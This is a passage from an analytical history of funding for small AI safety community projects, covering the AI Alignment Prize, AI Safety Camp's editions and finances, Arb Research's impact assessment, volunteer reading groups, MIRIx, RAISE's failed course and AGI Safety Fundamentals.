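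The forum still depended on donations to Lightcone. Habryka expected to close the organisation if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026, though he promised to find a home for LessWrong's content. One full-time alignment researcher said they wouldn't have made even a fraction of their progress without the two sites, and was giving Lightcone all the money they had set aside that year for reducing existential risk.

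### The AI Alignment Prize

A year before the forum opened, Christiano had tried paying authors directly. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 of Christiano's money for new ideas about alignment published online in the next two months. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev, who had written for MIRI's old forum, organised the contest, and Christiano made the final decisions. Entries could be any length, and the organisers offered feedback to people who submitted early.

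| Round | Closed | Entries | Awards | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

The prizes totalled $60,000, or about $3,500 per award. (LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for each round add up to $60,000.) The total is rather more than most small donors give and less than a large individual donor's usual gift. Unlike most donors of either kind, Christiano could judge the work himself. The money did not go through a charity, which kept things simple but made it harder for others to contribute. When a reader asked about adding money in a way that would qualify for tax relief, the organisers had no arrangement to offer, and someone suggested asking BERI.

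The prize produced some writing. Garrabrant won the first round with a post on how things go wrong when people optimise a measure instead of the goal it stands for. In the comments on Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano's *Announcement* (2018), he said the post had sat in his drafts for months, about 20 per cent written, and that he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize. The prize also got him into the habit of writing publicly. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round, said that without the prize she would probably have written her winning essay much later or not at all.

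Much of the money went to people who already had support for this work. Garrabrant and Kosoy, both affiliated with MIRI, won or shared six of the 17 awards. Those six were worth $28,000, nearly half of the total paid, including Demski's share of an award for *Embedded Agency*. The LessWrong team had already lined up that series for the forum's launch, so the prize probably isn't why it exists.

Readers had raised this problem after the second round, when Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to a 67-page paper that was evidently in progress before the contest. One commenter couldn't see the point of rewarding work that would have happened anyway. Someone who appears to be Christiano replied that people who do good alignment work should have plenty of money, and that a rule against rewarding planned work would only push winners to pretend they had needed the prize. This argument is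 stronger for a funder who plans to keep paying for years, because researchers can then plan around the money, than for a prize that lasted 14 months and never promised more than one further round.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev's final *Announcement* gave falling participation as the reason for ending the prize. Slepnev, who had suggested ending it, thought nobody would do good safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and admitted that he didn't enjoy running a project that wasn't growing. Some readers had stopped entering because they expected to lose to professionals. One exception was Alexander Turner, who developed his idea in his spare time, at perhaps five to ten hours a week, while working on computational molecule design.

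A bigger prize later attracted more people. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, asked for ways to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. It received 197 proposals, about twice as many as all four earlier rounds combined, and paid out $274,000. One of the earlier organisers had guessed that much larger sums would mostly attract bad entries, but the center judged 32 proposals to be worth at least $5,000 each. The field had also grown by then, and entrants had a specific problem to work on, so money wasn't the only difference.

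When the first prize ended, one commenter said AI safety camps had been a much more effective use of money. Another concluded that beginners needed small, steady support for study and mentoring, and that a contest was the wrong way to provide it.

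## AI Safety Camp from its first edition to its appeals for donations

AI Safety Camp started because Linda Linsefors wanted people to work with. In November 2017 she went to an effective altruism conference in London to look for a solution that would also help other aspiring AI safety researchers. She left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people to try doing research together. Tom McGrath overheard her talking about it and joined in. Remmelt Ellen met her while she was couchsurfing and helped her set up a Facebook group. Nandi Schoots and David Kristoffersson became organisers through the group, and all the organisers were volunteers.

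### Ten days in Gran Canaria

The organisers planned to test the idea on a dozen people in a holiday flat in April 2018 and hold the full camp in July. But about 30 people applied, most of them good candidates, so the organisers booked a whole hostel in Las Palmas and held the full camp in April, with 20 participants.

Participants proposed research topics and formed five teams around the most popular ones. The teams prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together in person for ten days. They had no teachers. A few senior researchers commented on their proposals, but many others were slow to answer the organisers' emails. AI Safety Camp wanted people who already took the risks from AI seriously and needed practice at research, and it did not try to persuade sceptics.

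The camp cost €11,572, or €579 per participant, not counting some things the organisers paid for themselves. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave €2,961 and MIRI €3,223. Greg Colbourn, who had also booked the original flat, gave €3,430, and Lotta and Claes Linsefors, presumably relatives of Linda, gave €4,000. These three people gave 55 per cent of the donations, a much larger share than individuals gave towards rebuilding LessWrong. They seem to have been close to the project, so their gifts aren't evidence that the camp could attract money from strangers.

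The organisers had hoped at least three participants would get funding or a research job within a year, and at least three did in less than a month. Paul Christiano gave one team $30,000 to continue its work, about twice what the camp had cost. At least two people changed their career plans, and eight more reported greater motivation or confidence. Many of the others were already junior researchers or had already decided to work on AI safety, so what they did next was not all due to the camp.

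Most of the organisers were exhausted afterwards and didn't want to run another camp soon. Some participants took over and held the second one near Prague that October.

### From a hostel to online teams

The third camp took place in Madrid in 2019. The fourth was planned for Toronto but moved online because of the pandemic. Every edition since has been online except a small, invitation-only one in 2022. From the fifth edition on, the online camps lasted several months, so people could take part alongside a degree or a job.

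This made the camp cheaper and easier to join, but participants seem to have enjoyed it less. Average satisfaction on AI Safety Camp's feedback forms was between 4.5 and 4.8 out of 5 for the first three camps and between 3.8 and 4.2 for the online ones, though the wording of the question changed in 2020. Participants also became less likely to say they would ask someone from another team for help, with the average answer falling from 3.3 out of 5 in 2020 to 2.5 by 2024.

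Mentors chose the topics for AI Safety Camp's sixth edition, in 2022. From the eighth, in 2023, the camp relied on research leads, who propose a project and run a team. Anyone with some research experience can apply to be a lead, and a year of a PhD or an earlier training programme is enough. An organiser helps each applicant turn their idea into a plan and judges only the revised plan. The camp then publishes the accepted plans, newcomers apply to the projects they like, and the leads interview them and choose their teams. For the 2026 edition, the camp required leads to spend at least ten hours a week on their projects.

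Sorting through applicants had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp, and the new format moved that work to the leads. Six people organised the first camp for 20 participants, while two organised the ninth for 122. The camp also no longer needed many established researchers, who had been hard to reach even in 2018. Linsefors argued that leading one well-planned project is much easier than being a good general mentor, so less experienced people can do it.

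### Who paid for each edition

The table combines the camp's own figures with grants listed in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). From the eighth edition on, participant counts exclude research leads.

| Edition | Held | Place | Participants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2018 | Gran Canaria | 20 | €13,614 from two organisations and three individuals |
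| 2 | October 2018 | near Prague | 27 | €13,834, funders unnamed |
| 3 | April–May 2019 | Madrid | 28 | $25,000 from the LTFF (April 2019) |
| 4 | May 2020 | online | 24 | $40,014, funders unnamed |
| 5 | January–May 2021 | online | 22 | $28,852 left over from edition 4 |
| 6 | January–June 2022 | online | 45 | $85,000 from the LTFF (April 2021), also meant for edition 7; $35,000 from SFP, a programme related to SFF (2021) |
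| 7 | October 2022 | near Prague | 11 | part of the LTFF grant above |
| 8 | January–June 2023 | online | 65 | grants from FTX, with $255,000 later frozen |
| 9 | January–April 2024 | online | 122 | $99,000 left from SFF, for stipends only |
| 10 | January–April 2025 | online | 156 | $65,500 through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors, $30,000 from SFF |
| 11 | January–April 2026 | online | 27 public projects | public appeal; $200,000 recommended by SFF (2025), of which $110,000 was a matching pledge |

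Individuals gave about $80,000, or a fifth, of the roughly $420,000 that the camp is known to have had available for its first ten editions. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, because the camp didn't name every funder and had already spent part of the SFF grant before the ninth edition. Almost all of the money from individuals came in 2018, before the camp had a record to show institutions, and in 2024, when institutions had mostly stopped funding it.

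The LTFF's $25,000 covered nearly the whole Madrid camp. Ellen, who was burned out at the time, later called that edition and the 2020 one the two weakest, and an experienced researcher called the Madrid camp "on the edge of fundable". Ellen said both had run on very little money. That seems wrong for 2020, when the camp finished with more than $28,000 unspent, presumably because it no longer had to house anyone in Toronto. He was more convincing when he said that irregular grants made planning hard, since organisers couldn't commit to the next edition without knowing whether anyone would pay for it.

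### The $28,000 threshold

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had funded some of the camp's grants. After it collapsed in November 2022, its creditors could try to recover money it had given away, so the camp froze $255,000 to cover possible claims. In June 2023 the organisers also had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Linsefors and Ellen decided to run the ninth edition as volunteers.

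The two organisers described this edition as running without funds, which was true of their own pay. The camp still had $99,000 from SFF, but could spend it only on stipends, and $93,600 went to participants. The restriction probably helped some people take part, but it left the organisers working unpaid while the camp gave out more money than ever before.

In early 2024, AI Safety Camp's organisers warned that the ninth camp might be the last. Lucius Bushnaq, who had attended the sixth edition and now worked at the safety organisation Apollo Research, gave €5,000. Five other donors offered a total of $7,000 through Manifund, where the camp had set a minimum of $28,000. AI Safety Camp explained in its appeal that it would receive none of the money offered there unless the total reached the minimum by the deadline.

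Suppose a donor considers offering $1,000. If everyone else offers less than $27,000 in total, the campaign fails and she loses nothing. If the others offer $28,000 or more, the camp reaches its minimum without her and her $1,000 pays for small improvements. Her gift decides the outcome only if the others' offers fall between those two amounts, and in that case it releases the full $28,000.

A funding threshold means donors needn't fear paying for a camp that never happens, but they are still tempted to let others pay. It can also reassure donors who aren't sure the camp is good. During the next year's appeal, one donor said he was puzzled that others weren't keen to fund the camp, but had made an offer anyway because it would count only if they gave about 30 times as much. That is sensible if the other donors have looked closely at the project, but if they are all relying on one another,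 the campaign can succeed without anyone having checked it.

The $28,000 minimum was also well below what a camp cost. AI Safety Camp budgeted $58,000 for a basic edition, nearly all of it to pay two organisers for four months, and $313,000 for a normal one with three organisers and stipends. Linsefors thought Ellen had chosen the minimum hoping that more money would come from elsewhere. If it didn't, they would still try to run something, but Linsefors would probably quit afterwards. Donors who got the campaign just past the minimum might therefore have paid for one pared-down edition and then lost the camp's founder. Bushnaq's €5,000 didn't count towards the minimum because he gave it outside Manifund.

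The appeal worked, although the organisers had to ask Manifund for two more weeks. They raised $65,500 on Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from SFF. Austin Chen of Manifund was pleased that the money came from many members of the community rather than one large funder. Some gifts must have been much bigger than the first five offers, which averaged $1,400. Ellen thanked one donor for "making the next AI Safety Camp happen". Later in 2024 the organisers found enough money to pay themselves for the ninth and tenth editions, but they limited stipends for the tenth to participants in low-income countries.

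One reader asked why former participants, who knew the camp best, didn't cover the shortfall. The basic edition would have cost about $230 per person if split among the 251 people who had attended the first eight camps. The organisers had asked them for donations and received some. Many were students or early in their careers, so their failure to cover the full amount is weak evidence against the camp.

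### Arb Research's assessment

The organisers told donors that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. The figure came from Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the organisers had commissioned.

Sam Holton, who led the work, examined the publication records of 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. He found 21 who had published nothing before the camp and had since published something on AI, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. After he removed those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, there were eight people left, or 7.9 per cent of the 101, who had plausibly turned towards AI safety after attending.

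Arb also surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer such a survey. If no one who didn't reply had changed course because of the camp, the rate would be four in 249, or 1.6 per cent. Arb put most weight on the publication records and estimated the rate at 5 to 10 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence.

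Arb used the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year and assumed 100 participants. The camp would cost $12,000 per new researcher on the lowest budget if 5 per cent of participants became researchers, and $30,000 on the highest budget if 10 per cent did. The other two combinations give $6,000 and $60,000, so the headline range covers only the middle of Arb's estimates. At the survey's lowest rate, the cost would be between about $37,000 and $187,000.

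The cheaper budget included no stipends or continuous support for teams, and there is no particular reason to expect a camp run on it to produce researchers at the same rate as earlier camps. The estimate also has no comparison group. People who apply to an AI safety camp are already trying to enter the field, so some of the eight would probably have published anyway. The sixth edition turned down about 180 applicants, and their later careers would have made a useful, if imperfect, comparison.

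The headline sums also leave out the participants' time. A hundred people working ten hours a week for three months put in about 13,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $260,000, or $26,000 to $52,000 for each new researcher at Arb's preferred rates. Most participants presumably learned something in those hours, so only part of this amount should be counted toward producing the few who became researchers, but the total is large compared with the headline sums.

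Arb didn't try to judge how good the new researchers were, which critics thought mattered most because a few people may produce most of the valuable work in a field. The ratio also excludes the cost of supporting researchers after the camp, which Arb estimated from the LTFF's grants at about $80,000 a year each. A funder that paid that salary itself would spend more on a researcher's first year than on the camp that produced them. If money was already scarcer than people, training more researchers would achieve little.

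The assessment also had conflicts of interest. Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp, and the camp listed Arb among the organisations that grew out of it. The assessment presented Leech as typical of the researchers the camp had produced. Holton had no connection with the camp and worked independently, though the directors and the organisers could comment before publication. Ellen agreed that readers should treat the results with some scepticism.

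Holton had expected to find hardly anyone whose career the camp had changed, and was surprised by how many he found. His evidence supports the claim that the camp brought some people into the field who might not have entered it otherwise. It isn't good enough to rank the camp against other programmes by cost.

### Habryka's objection and the comparison with MATS

Oliver Habryka had helped choose the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp and still thought they were good. But he recommended against funding a later online edition, which he thought was the 2023 one. Because the camp now depended so heavily on its research leads, he judged it mainly by them and their projects, and he was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few. The leads seemed so much weaker than in past years that he didn't think he could learn much about the new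 camp from the results of earlier ones.

A strong objection to the evidence in the camp's favour is that it predates the switch to research leads. Everyone whose publications Arb examined had attended before then. Bushnaq and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo who also defended the camp, both attended the sixth edition, when mentors chose the topics and the organisers accepted 49 of 229 applicants, compared with 156 of 240 for the ninth.

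Bushnaq looked briefly at the ninth edition's projects and thought they were no worse on average than those in his year, which surprised him because established mentors hadn't proposed them. Participants' ratings slightly support both sides. Asked how likely they were to recommend the camp to a friend, they gave an average of 8.7 out of 10 in the sixth edition, 7.6 in the eighth and 8.3 in the ninth, though only 19, 34 and 44 people answered. The eighth edition, the first under research leads, seems to have been less popular than the sixth, and the average recovered most of that drop in the ninth.

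Another critic compared the camp with MATS, a full-time programme that places a small number of people with well-known researchers. The critic thought there was a more than 30 per cent chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down. MATS had become more prestigious, so the strongest applicants would probably go there, and the camp might waste experienced researchers' time on weaker applicants. Of the papers the camp listed as its own, only two dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop.

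Linsefors accepted that the camp's participants were less talented on average. She recommended MATS to anyone who could get in, but said it couldn't grow quickly because it depended on a small group of famous mentors. In her view, anyone who thinks only programmes like MATS are worth running must believe both that only the top talent matters and that MATS never rejects anyone worth training. She wasn't sure the first belief was wrong, but found the second absurd. Some participants had gone on to MATS after the camp, and others had jobs they couldn't leave for a full-time programme.

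Hobbhahn found MATS more useful than the camp but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. An organiser put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS spent around $50,000, which would make the camp between 17 and 83 times cheaper. Hobbhahn also thought the camp suited people at an earlier stage, so the comparison mostly shows that a small donor can pay for several places at the camp but only a fraction of a place at MATS.

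On the papers, Linsefors replied that most of the camp's value came from what people learned, and that former participants had published plenty of work that wasn't on the list. This is a fair answer, but it makes the camp harder to judge, because nobody can tell how much of that later work the participants would have done anyway.

The critic also doubted Ellen's judgement. Ellen believes that AI far more capable than humans cannot be made safe, and he had promoted an outside writer's arguments for that view, arguments the critic considered crankery. Ellen admitted that he had posted some of this material before it was clear enough, but said that critics were dismissing the reasoning on first impressions. He pointed out that the researcher Anders Sandberg had spent six hours discussing it. From the ninth edition, Ellen selected the projects that aimed to stop or restrict AI development, while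 Linsefors selected the rest, the large majority. One former participant said the camp had been fantastic even though Ellen had been posting similar things during their edition.

Linsefors required each project lead to have a reasonable plan that was unlikely to do harm, and to explain how the work could reduce the risks from AI. Linsefors didn't try to pick the best research directions, and left participants, as adults, to read the plans and decide for themselves. Chris Leong, who had attended the camp and led a project, thought this expected too much of newcomers, who often can't yet tell a promising project from a poor one. Linsefors admitted that one participant had regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

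Habryka was right to care about the quality of the projects if the funder's aim was good research. But a mediocre project may be good enough for people finding out whether they like research at all, as it often is for undergraduates. A few projects also did very well. The camp counts about $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began there, including $594,000 for a single policy project from the eighth edition, the first with research leads. One success doesn't show that the average project was good, but a programme that spends little on each project can be worth funding even if many of them fail.

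The camp was also badly exposed to one person's opinion. Its appeal said that the same evaluator, apparently Habryka, had assessed it for both SFF and the LTFF. Bushnaq thought the failure to get a grant was weak evidence that a project was bad. Someone who had decided against the camp, presumably Habryka again, agreed, because the field had so few funders. (Open Philanthropy's programmes suited the camp poorly.)

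### The eleventh edition and after

For the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp told donors what it could do with different amounts. With $15,000, the organisers would support ten projects but not run a full camp. With $40,000, plus $21,000 left from earlier editions, they could pay two organisers $30,500 each and host 25 projects. With $70,000, they could hire a third organiser and host 35 projects. With $300,000, they could host 40 and pay stipends.

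Going from the first funding level to the second would cost about $1,700 per extra project, and going from the second to the third would cost $3,000. The last $230,000 would add only five projects, so nearly all of it was for stipends. A donor who mainly wanted to give more newcomers a chance had good reason to help the camp reach $70,000 and then give elsewhere, unless many newcomers couldn't take part without a stipend.

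Chen made a small donation but hesitated to give more. He knew few of the people involved, was puzzled that other funders weren't interested, and disliked the projects that campaigned to stop or pause AI. Linsefors was also leaving. She said she was tired of organising but still thought the camp was great.

Another reader suggested letting donors fund only technical research or only advocacy. AI Safety Camp had offered in its previous appeal to earmark gifts, but was now reluctant. Ellen said that organisers spent more than half their time on work that served every project, and that raising money separately could cause conflict inside the camp. Both points are reasonable, but the policy meant Chen couldn't support the research without also supporting campaigns he opposed.

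The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) then recommended $200,000 for the camp in 2025, more than all the private donations for the tenth edition combined. The camp could count on $90,000, including $20,000 that SFF had already awarded, but would get the other $110,000 only by raising matching donations. According to SFF's lists, the six evaluators in the main group recommended nothing for the camp, and the whole amount came from a separate group of three who focused on freedom. One of the three, Zvi Mowshowitz, had written in 2024 that if he were going to back a programme for new talent, he would start with this one. Another, Nell Watson, had praised the camp for supporting her projects over several editions. The third is anonymous. At least two of the three were therefore already sympathetic to the camp, which had earlier lost money when one evaluator disliked its projects.

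The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026 with 27 public projects, close to what the organisers had promised for $40,000. When they invited project leads in autumn 2025, they had no money for stipends. By then they knew of ten organisations that former participants had founded and 43 jobs in AI safety that former participants had taken, including one at OpenAI, although the organisers consider working there harmful on balance.

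In its appeal for a twelfth edition, AI Safety Camp said that up to $90,000 of SFF's matching pledge was still unclaimed. Another notice put the unclaimed amount at $50,000. If that is the later figure, donors had unlocked about $60,000 by then. The appeal was still open in June 2026, after the match had ended. The camp was asking for $126,000 to cover organisers' salaries and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. This was about three times what it had needed to raise for a basic eleventh edition. Another $54,000 would let it plan further ahead and look for an additional organiser.

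## Reading groups and courses run by volunteers

Even a minimal AI Safety Camp needed money to cover its organisers' living costs. A reading group can start without funding, because it needs only a few people willing to talk, a free video call and someone to choose a paper.

### The AISafety.com reading group

In January 2017, Søren Elverlin posted *AI Safety reading group* on LessWrong to invite readers to a weekly discussion he was already hosting. The next meeting covered an article by Kaj Sotala on how quickly people might develop superintelligent AI. Elverlin published slides beforehand and presented the article himself, so people could join in without having read it.

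The format has hardly changed since. People introduce themselves, the host summarises the reading for 20 to 30 minutes, and after the discussion the group picks the next reading. Elverlin's group also posts the summaries on YouTube, according to its EA Forum page, *AISafety.com Reading Group*. A notice titled *AI Safety Reading Group* lists Paul Christiano, Eric Drexler and Robin Hanson among the group's guests by 2019. Anyone with Skype could join and question them.

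The group had slowed to meeting every two weeks by 2021 but was meeting weekly again by autumn 2025. *AISafety.com Reading Group session 328* announced a discussion of one chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If Elverlin has numbered the sessions consistently, the group has averaged about three a month for nearly nine years.

There are no published accounts or attendance figures for the group, so outsiders can't work out its cost per person. It can't have needed much money. Its main resource was probably Elverlin's time. If he spent six hours on each session, including reading the article and making the slides, 328 sessions took him almost 2,000 hours.

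The AISafety.com website, which lists resources for people entering the field, is a separate project. Volunteers built it while Elverlin paid its bills himself, according to Alignment Ecosystem Development's *AISafety.com Fundraiser*. That appeal asked for money to pay designers and developers, and its public total was $0, with a first milestone of $100. The site still relied partly on volunteers in 2026, when *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* offered them free beds and meals for a four-day working weekend in September.

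### MIRIx

The MIRIx groups had a funder from early on. MIRI was running research workshops, and Scott Garrabrant and a few others wanted to hold their own, which they first called "mini" MIRI workshops. MIRI worried that people would think it was running them, so it suggested the name MIRIx, after the independently organised TEDx talks.

MIRI offered to reimburse organisers' expenses. A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers over snacks and going out to dinner, or several days of research on one problem. MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to a group's first meeting, or had one join by Skype. It also wrote a guide to running a research group and later made it public.

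MIRI wanted more people to think about AI safety, but it was also looking for researchers to invite to its main workshops and perhaps hire. This gave it a reason to pay for the groups that an ordinary donor didn't have. Vanessa Kosoy, who won a round of the AI Alignment Prize and was affiliated with MIRI, was a contact for one of the groups. She may well have become affiliated with MIRI without the group.

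MIRI lists 15 groups, from Los Angeles to Kagoshima, though they may not all have been active at once. It ended the programme in 2024 and doesn't seem to have published what it spent. If each group had claimed $100 a month for food and drink, the total would have been $18,000 a year. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, since one research workshop with travel and accommodation might cost more than a year of dinners.

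### What five volunteers are worth

The unpaid time behind groups like these can be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year. If five volunteers each give six hours a week for a year, they work 1,560 hours in total. Paying for those hours would cost $23,400 at $15 an hour, $31,200 at $20, or $46,800 at $30. At $20 an hour, each volunteer gives time worth $6,240, which is more than many small donors give in cash.

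Whether the volunteers' time should count as a contribution depends on what they are doing. Someone who spends an evening discussing a paper she wanted to read anyway mostly benefits herself, so it would be odd to count that time as a contribution to the reading group. Elverlin's preparation is different because he did it for other people. A reading group therefore needs few resources, even counting everyone's time, provided one person is happy to keep hosting. A course needs many more because most of the work goes into material for strangers.

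### RAISE and its plan for a course

Toon Alfrink was a bachelor's student in the Netherlands when he launched the project that became RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence). He knew perhaps 20 people in the local rationalist community and had 10 to 15 hours a week to spare. He had recently visited Berkeley, where people were talking about a prediction that superhuman AI was only 15 years away, and he felt he had to do something.

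*Announcing AASAA* set out the plan in June 2017, when the project was still called Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia. Alfrink estimated that there were about 50 AI safety researchers. He knew talented people who wanted to join them but had to learn the subject from the original papers, alone and with no guarantee of a job afterwards. He planned to turn the papers into a free online course, then use it to persuade universities to teach the subject.

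One reader doubted that dedicated explainers could do this well. The best explanations he knew came from researchers who taught part-time, and he thought students needed contact with people doing the research. Funders later raised a similar objection.

RAISE started with corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. By early 2018 its volunteer study group had found and summarised nine relevant papers, drawn four mind maps of the ideas and written 12 scripts, and RAISE had finished one prototype lesson. A reader who tried the lesson thought it was a decent introduction to its subject. Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, filmed the lectures, and a Dutch company that taught statistics online let RAISE use its software for free.

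That lesson had taken about three months. In *Raising funds to establish a new AI Safety charity*, Alfrink estimated that at this speed the team would need another six months to finish covering corrigibility and more than five years to cover the whole field, which he wanted to do in two years.

More than 80 people had offered to help RAISE, but most didn't turn up consistently. RAISE kept having to train new people and couldn't predict how many would come in a given week or how good their work would be. In January 2018 its plan, *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, listed five people with overall responsibility, including Remmelt Ellen of AI Safety Camp, and set a minimum of one full day a week for each. Another ten people belonged to the study group, where the minimum was four hours a week. If all fifteen had worked those minimums for a year, they would have given 4,160 hours, worth about $83,000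 at $20 an hour. Even half that time would have been worth more than the $30,000 RAISE was trying to raise for its first year.

### Two months of money at a time

Alfrink hoped to hire someone to write the course and supervise a smaller, more reliable group of volunteers. He asked for $30,000, set a second target of another $30,000, and thought RAISE could make good use of well over $200,000. The amount he raised and the names of the donors aren't public. In his *RAISE post-mortem* (2019), he thanked many individuals for time or money and mentioned occasional grants from "a couple of prominent AIS organizations".

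These funds could support about one full-time person on a low wage. RAISE never had more than about two months' money, so Alfrink spent nearly all his time on fundraising and administration and had little left to check the lessons. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2018) records that MIRI received $150,000 in June 2018 to give programmers stipends and guidance while they moved into AI safety. A large foundation was evidently willing to pay for newcomers to retrain, but it gave this money, five times RAISE's first target, to an institution at the centre of the field.

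About a year in, RAISE moved to the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, where people working on effective altruism projects could live very cheaply. Greg Colbourn, who had helped pay for the first AI Safety Camp, had founded the hotel. RAISE soon had the equivalent of about four full-time staff, and production sped up. The staff included Davide Zagami, who led work on the lessons, and Hoagy Cunningham. Alfrink also worked part-time as one of the hotel's managers (*EA Hotel Fundraiser 2*, 2019).

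The hotel could do this because it cost so little. *EA Hotel Fundraiser 3* put the full cost of hosting someone at under £6,000 a year, so four people would have cost less than £24,000, or roughly $31,000. That is about the same as the figure for the five part-time volunteers' hours in the earlier example, but it supported four people working full time. Much of the difference came from the residents going without normal salaries.

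Small donors paid for a good part of the hotel. *EA Hotel Fundraiser 6* reported that hosting residents had cost about £110,400 by the end of October 2019, and that residents had paid £17,900 of this. The hotel had also raised £44,200 from 69 donors, an average of £640 each, not counting Colbourn's own money. Some residents' employers contributed to their stays, though it isn't clear whether RAISE did. The hotel had about 20 residents, working on subjects ranging from insect welfare to video games, and many of its donors may never have heard of RAISE.

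### The launch and the two refusals

In February 2019, *RAISE is launching their MVP* announced regular lessons on two subjects. One was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. RAISE's staff wrote eight lessons on it from research papers and published them between 4 March and 22 April. The other was Paul Christiano's proposal for training powerful AI systems with help from weaker ones. Those lessons were largely adapted from his LessWrong posts, and the team expected to publish them in four weeks. A third set of lessons taught logic, set theory and computability, which were useful for MIRI's kind of mathematics but not for machine learning. Students had to buy textbooks to follow this set.

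RAISE tested the course in April, under a one-month deadline from a funder, and got no positive result. The trial had few participants, their results varied widely, and RAISE hadn't tested what they knew beforehand. Its software also couldn't show how much people were using the lessons. The trial was therefore very weak evidence about whether the course worked, but it left RAISE without the evidence of success it needed.

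A major AI safety research organisation, which asked Alfrink not to name it, then stopped its experimental funding for RAISE. The Long-Term Future Fund also turned RAISE down. Alfrink took that refusal especially seriously because the fund didn't seem short of money. Earlier that year, he had argued that effective altruism lacked people to evaluate projects. He now asked the funders what version of RAISE they would support. As he understood the answer, they shared his aim but didn't think the course was coming together well enough to continue. Another person in the field told him that AI safety needed better research more than it needed more researchers.

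In June, *Our plan for 2019-2020* proposed dropping the course in favour of research and consulting on how the field trained people. Alfrink believed a grantmaker had suggested something like this, but the grantmaker replied that he had recommended nearly the opposite. He wanted the team to work out for itself what would make AI go well, and thought RAISE had always been too quick to tell others what to learn. Another commenter objected that even people who had studied that question for years might not know the answer. The commenter added that nobody could tell quickly whether a newcomer's theory was any good, so it might be safer to recommend a concrete short-term project.

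That seems right to me as a criticism of the advice, though not of the refusal.

 The team had little research experience, and a funder could reasonably doubt its choice of lessons without having a better project to offer.

RAISE stopped operating that month. Alfrink was out of money, tired, and had come to think the project mattered less than he'd believed. A funder had tentatively offered him a personal grant to step back and think about what the field needed, but he declined it for career reasons and took a job as a software developer at a Dutch state bank. The Long-Term Future Fund did give Miles a grant to keep making educational material, so it wasn't against paying for teaching.

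In September, Leong (2019), an AI Safety Camp participant, asked in *Why were people skeptical about RAISE?* whether the doubters had disliked the goal itself. Oliver Habryka answered that he had mostly been sceptical because the team seemed to have no experience of alignment research and lacked the technical background it was trying to teach. Alfrink largely agreed, writing that he had started without much technical understanding, dedicated co-founders or contacts among funders. He called the attempt "downright quixotic".

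He advised his former self not to rely on volunteers, to talk to established researchers early, and to have savings, expertise and a funding plan before starting. This is sensible advice for a founder, but if everyone followed it, a field would get few new projects from people who weren't already well connected or fairly well off.

### Why AGI Safety Fundamentals did better

By November 2021, a student group in Cambridge, England, was running AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher whom Alfrink had thanked for helping RAISE, wrote the curriculum. Participants spent about four hours a week for eight weeks on existing articles and papers, and met in small groups to discuss them. The course resembled Elverlin's reading group, with a fixed syllabus and an end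 date.

The course grew into BlueDot Impact, an organisation backed by large funders. According to Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, BlueDot ran its first course in 2022 with 400 participants and has since trained thousands.

Alfrink added a note to his post-mortem comparing the two projects. He concluded that the main difference was the Cambridge course's use of existing material, which made it far easier to produce, and not money, time or senior staff. He was "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of doing the same.

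RAISE's own experience partly supports him. It expected to take four weeks to publish the lessons adapted from Christiano's posts and about ten to publish its original lessons, though publication schedules are only a rough guide to the work involved. Timing helped the Cambridge course too. The Alignment Forum's introductory series didn't begin until late 2018, so an organiser in 2021 had much more readable material to choose from. But Elverlin was already finding something to discuss every week in 2017, and RAISE had nine papers on corrigibility that a group could have read together.

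Alfrink probably gives too little weight to staff. Even when a course uses existing texts, someone has to decide which articles a beginner should read and in what order, and Ngo knew the research well enough to do that. RAISE had advice from researchers, including Ngo, but people who were still learning the subject ran the project and wrote most of the lessons. The Cambridge organisers needed only a little of an expert's time because they used existing texts, while RAISE would have needed experts for months to write and check lectures of the same standard.

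Money's role is harder to judge because the cost of the first Cambridge courses isn't public. Large funders surely helped BlueDot hire staff and teach thousands of people, but a student group had started the course before BlueDot existed. The group could also show a funder a class of students within weeks of choosing the readings, whereas RAISE had spent most of two years making lessons before it had anyone to test them on.

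## Pooled funds: the Long-Term Future Fund and its successors

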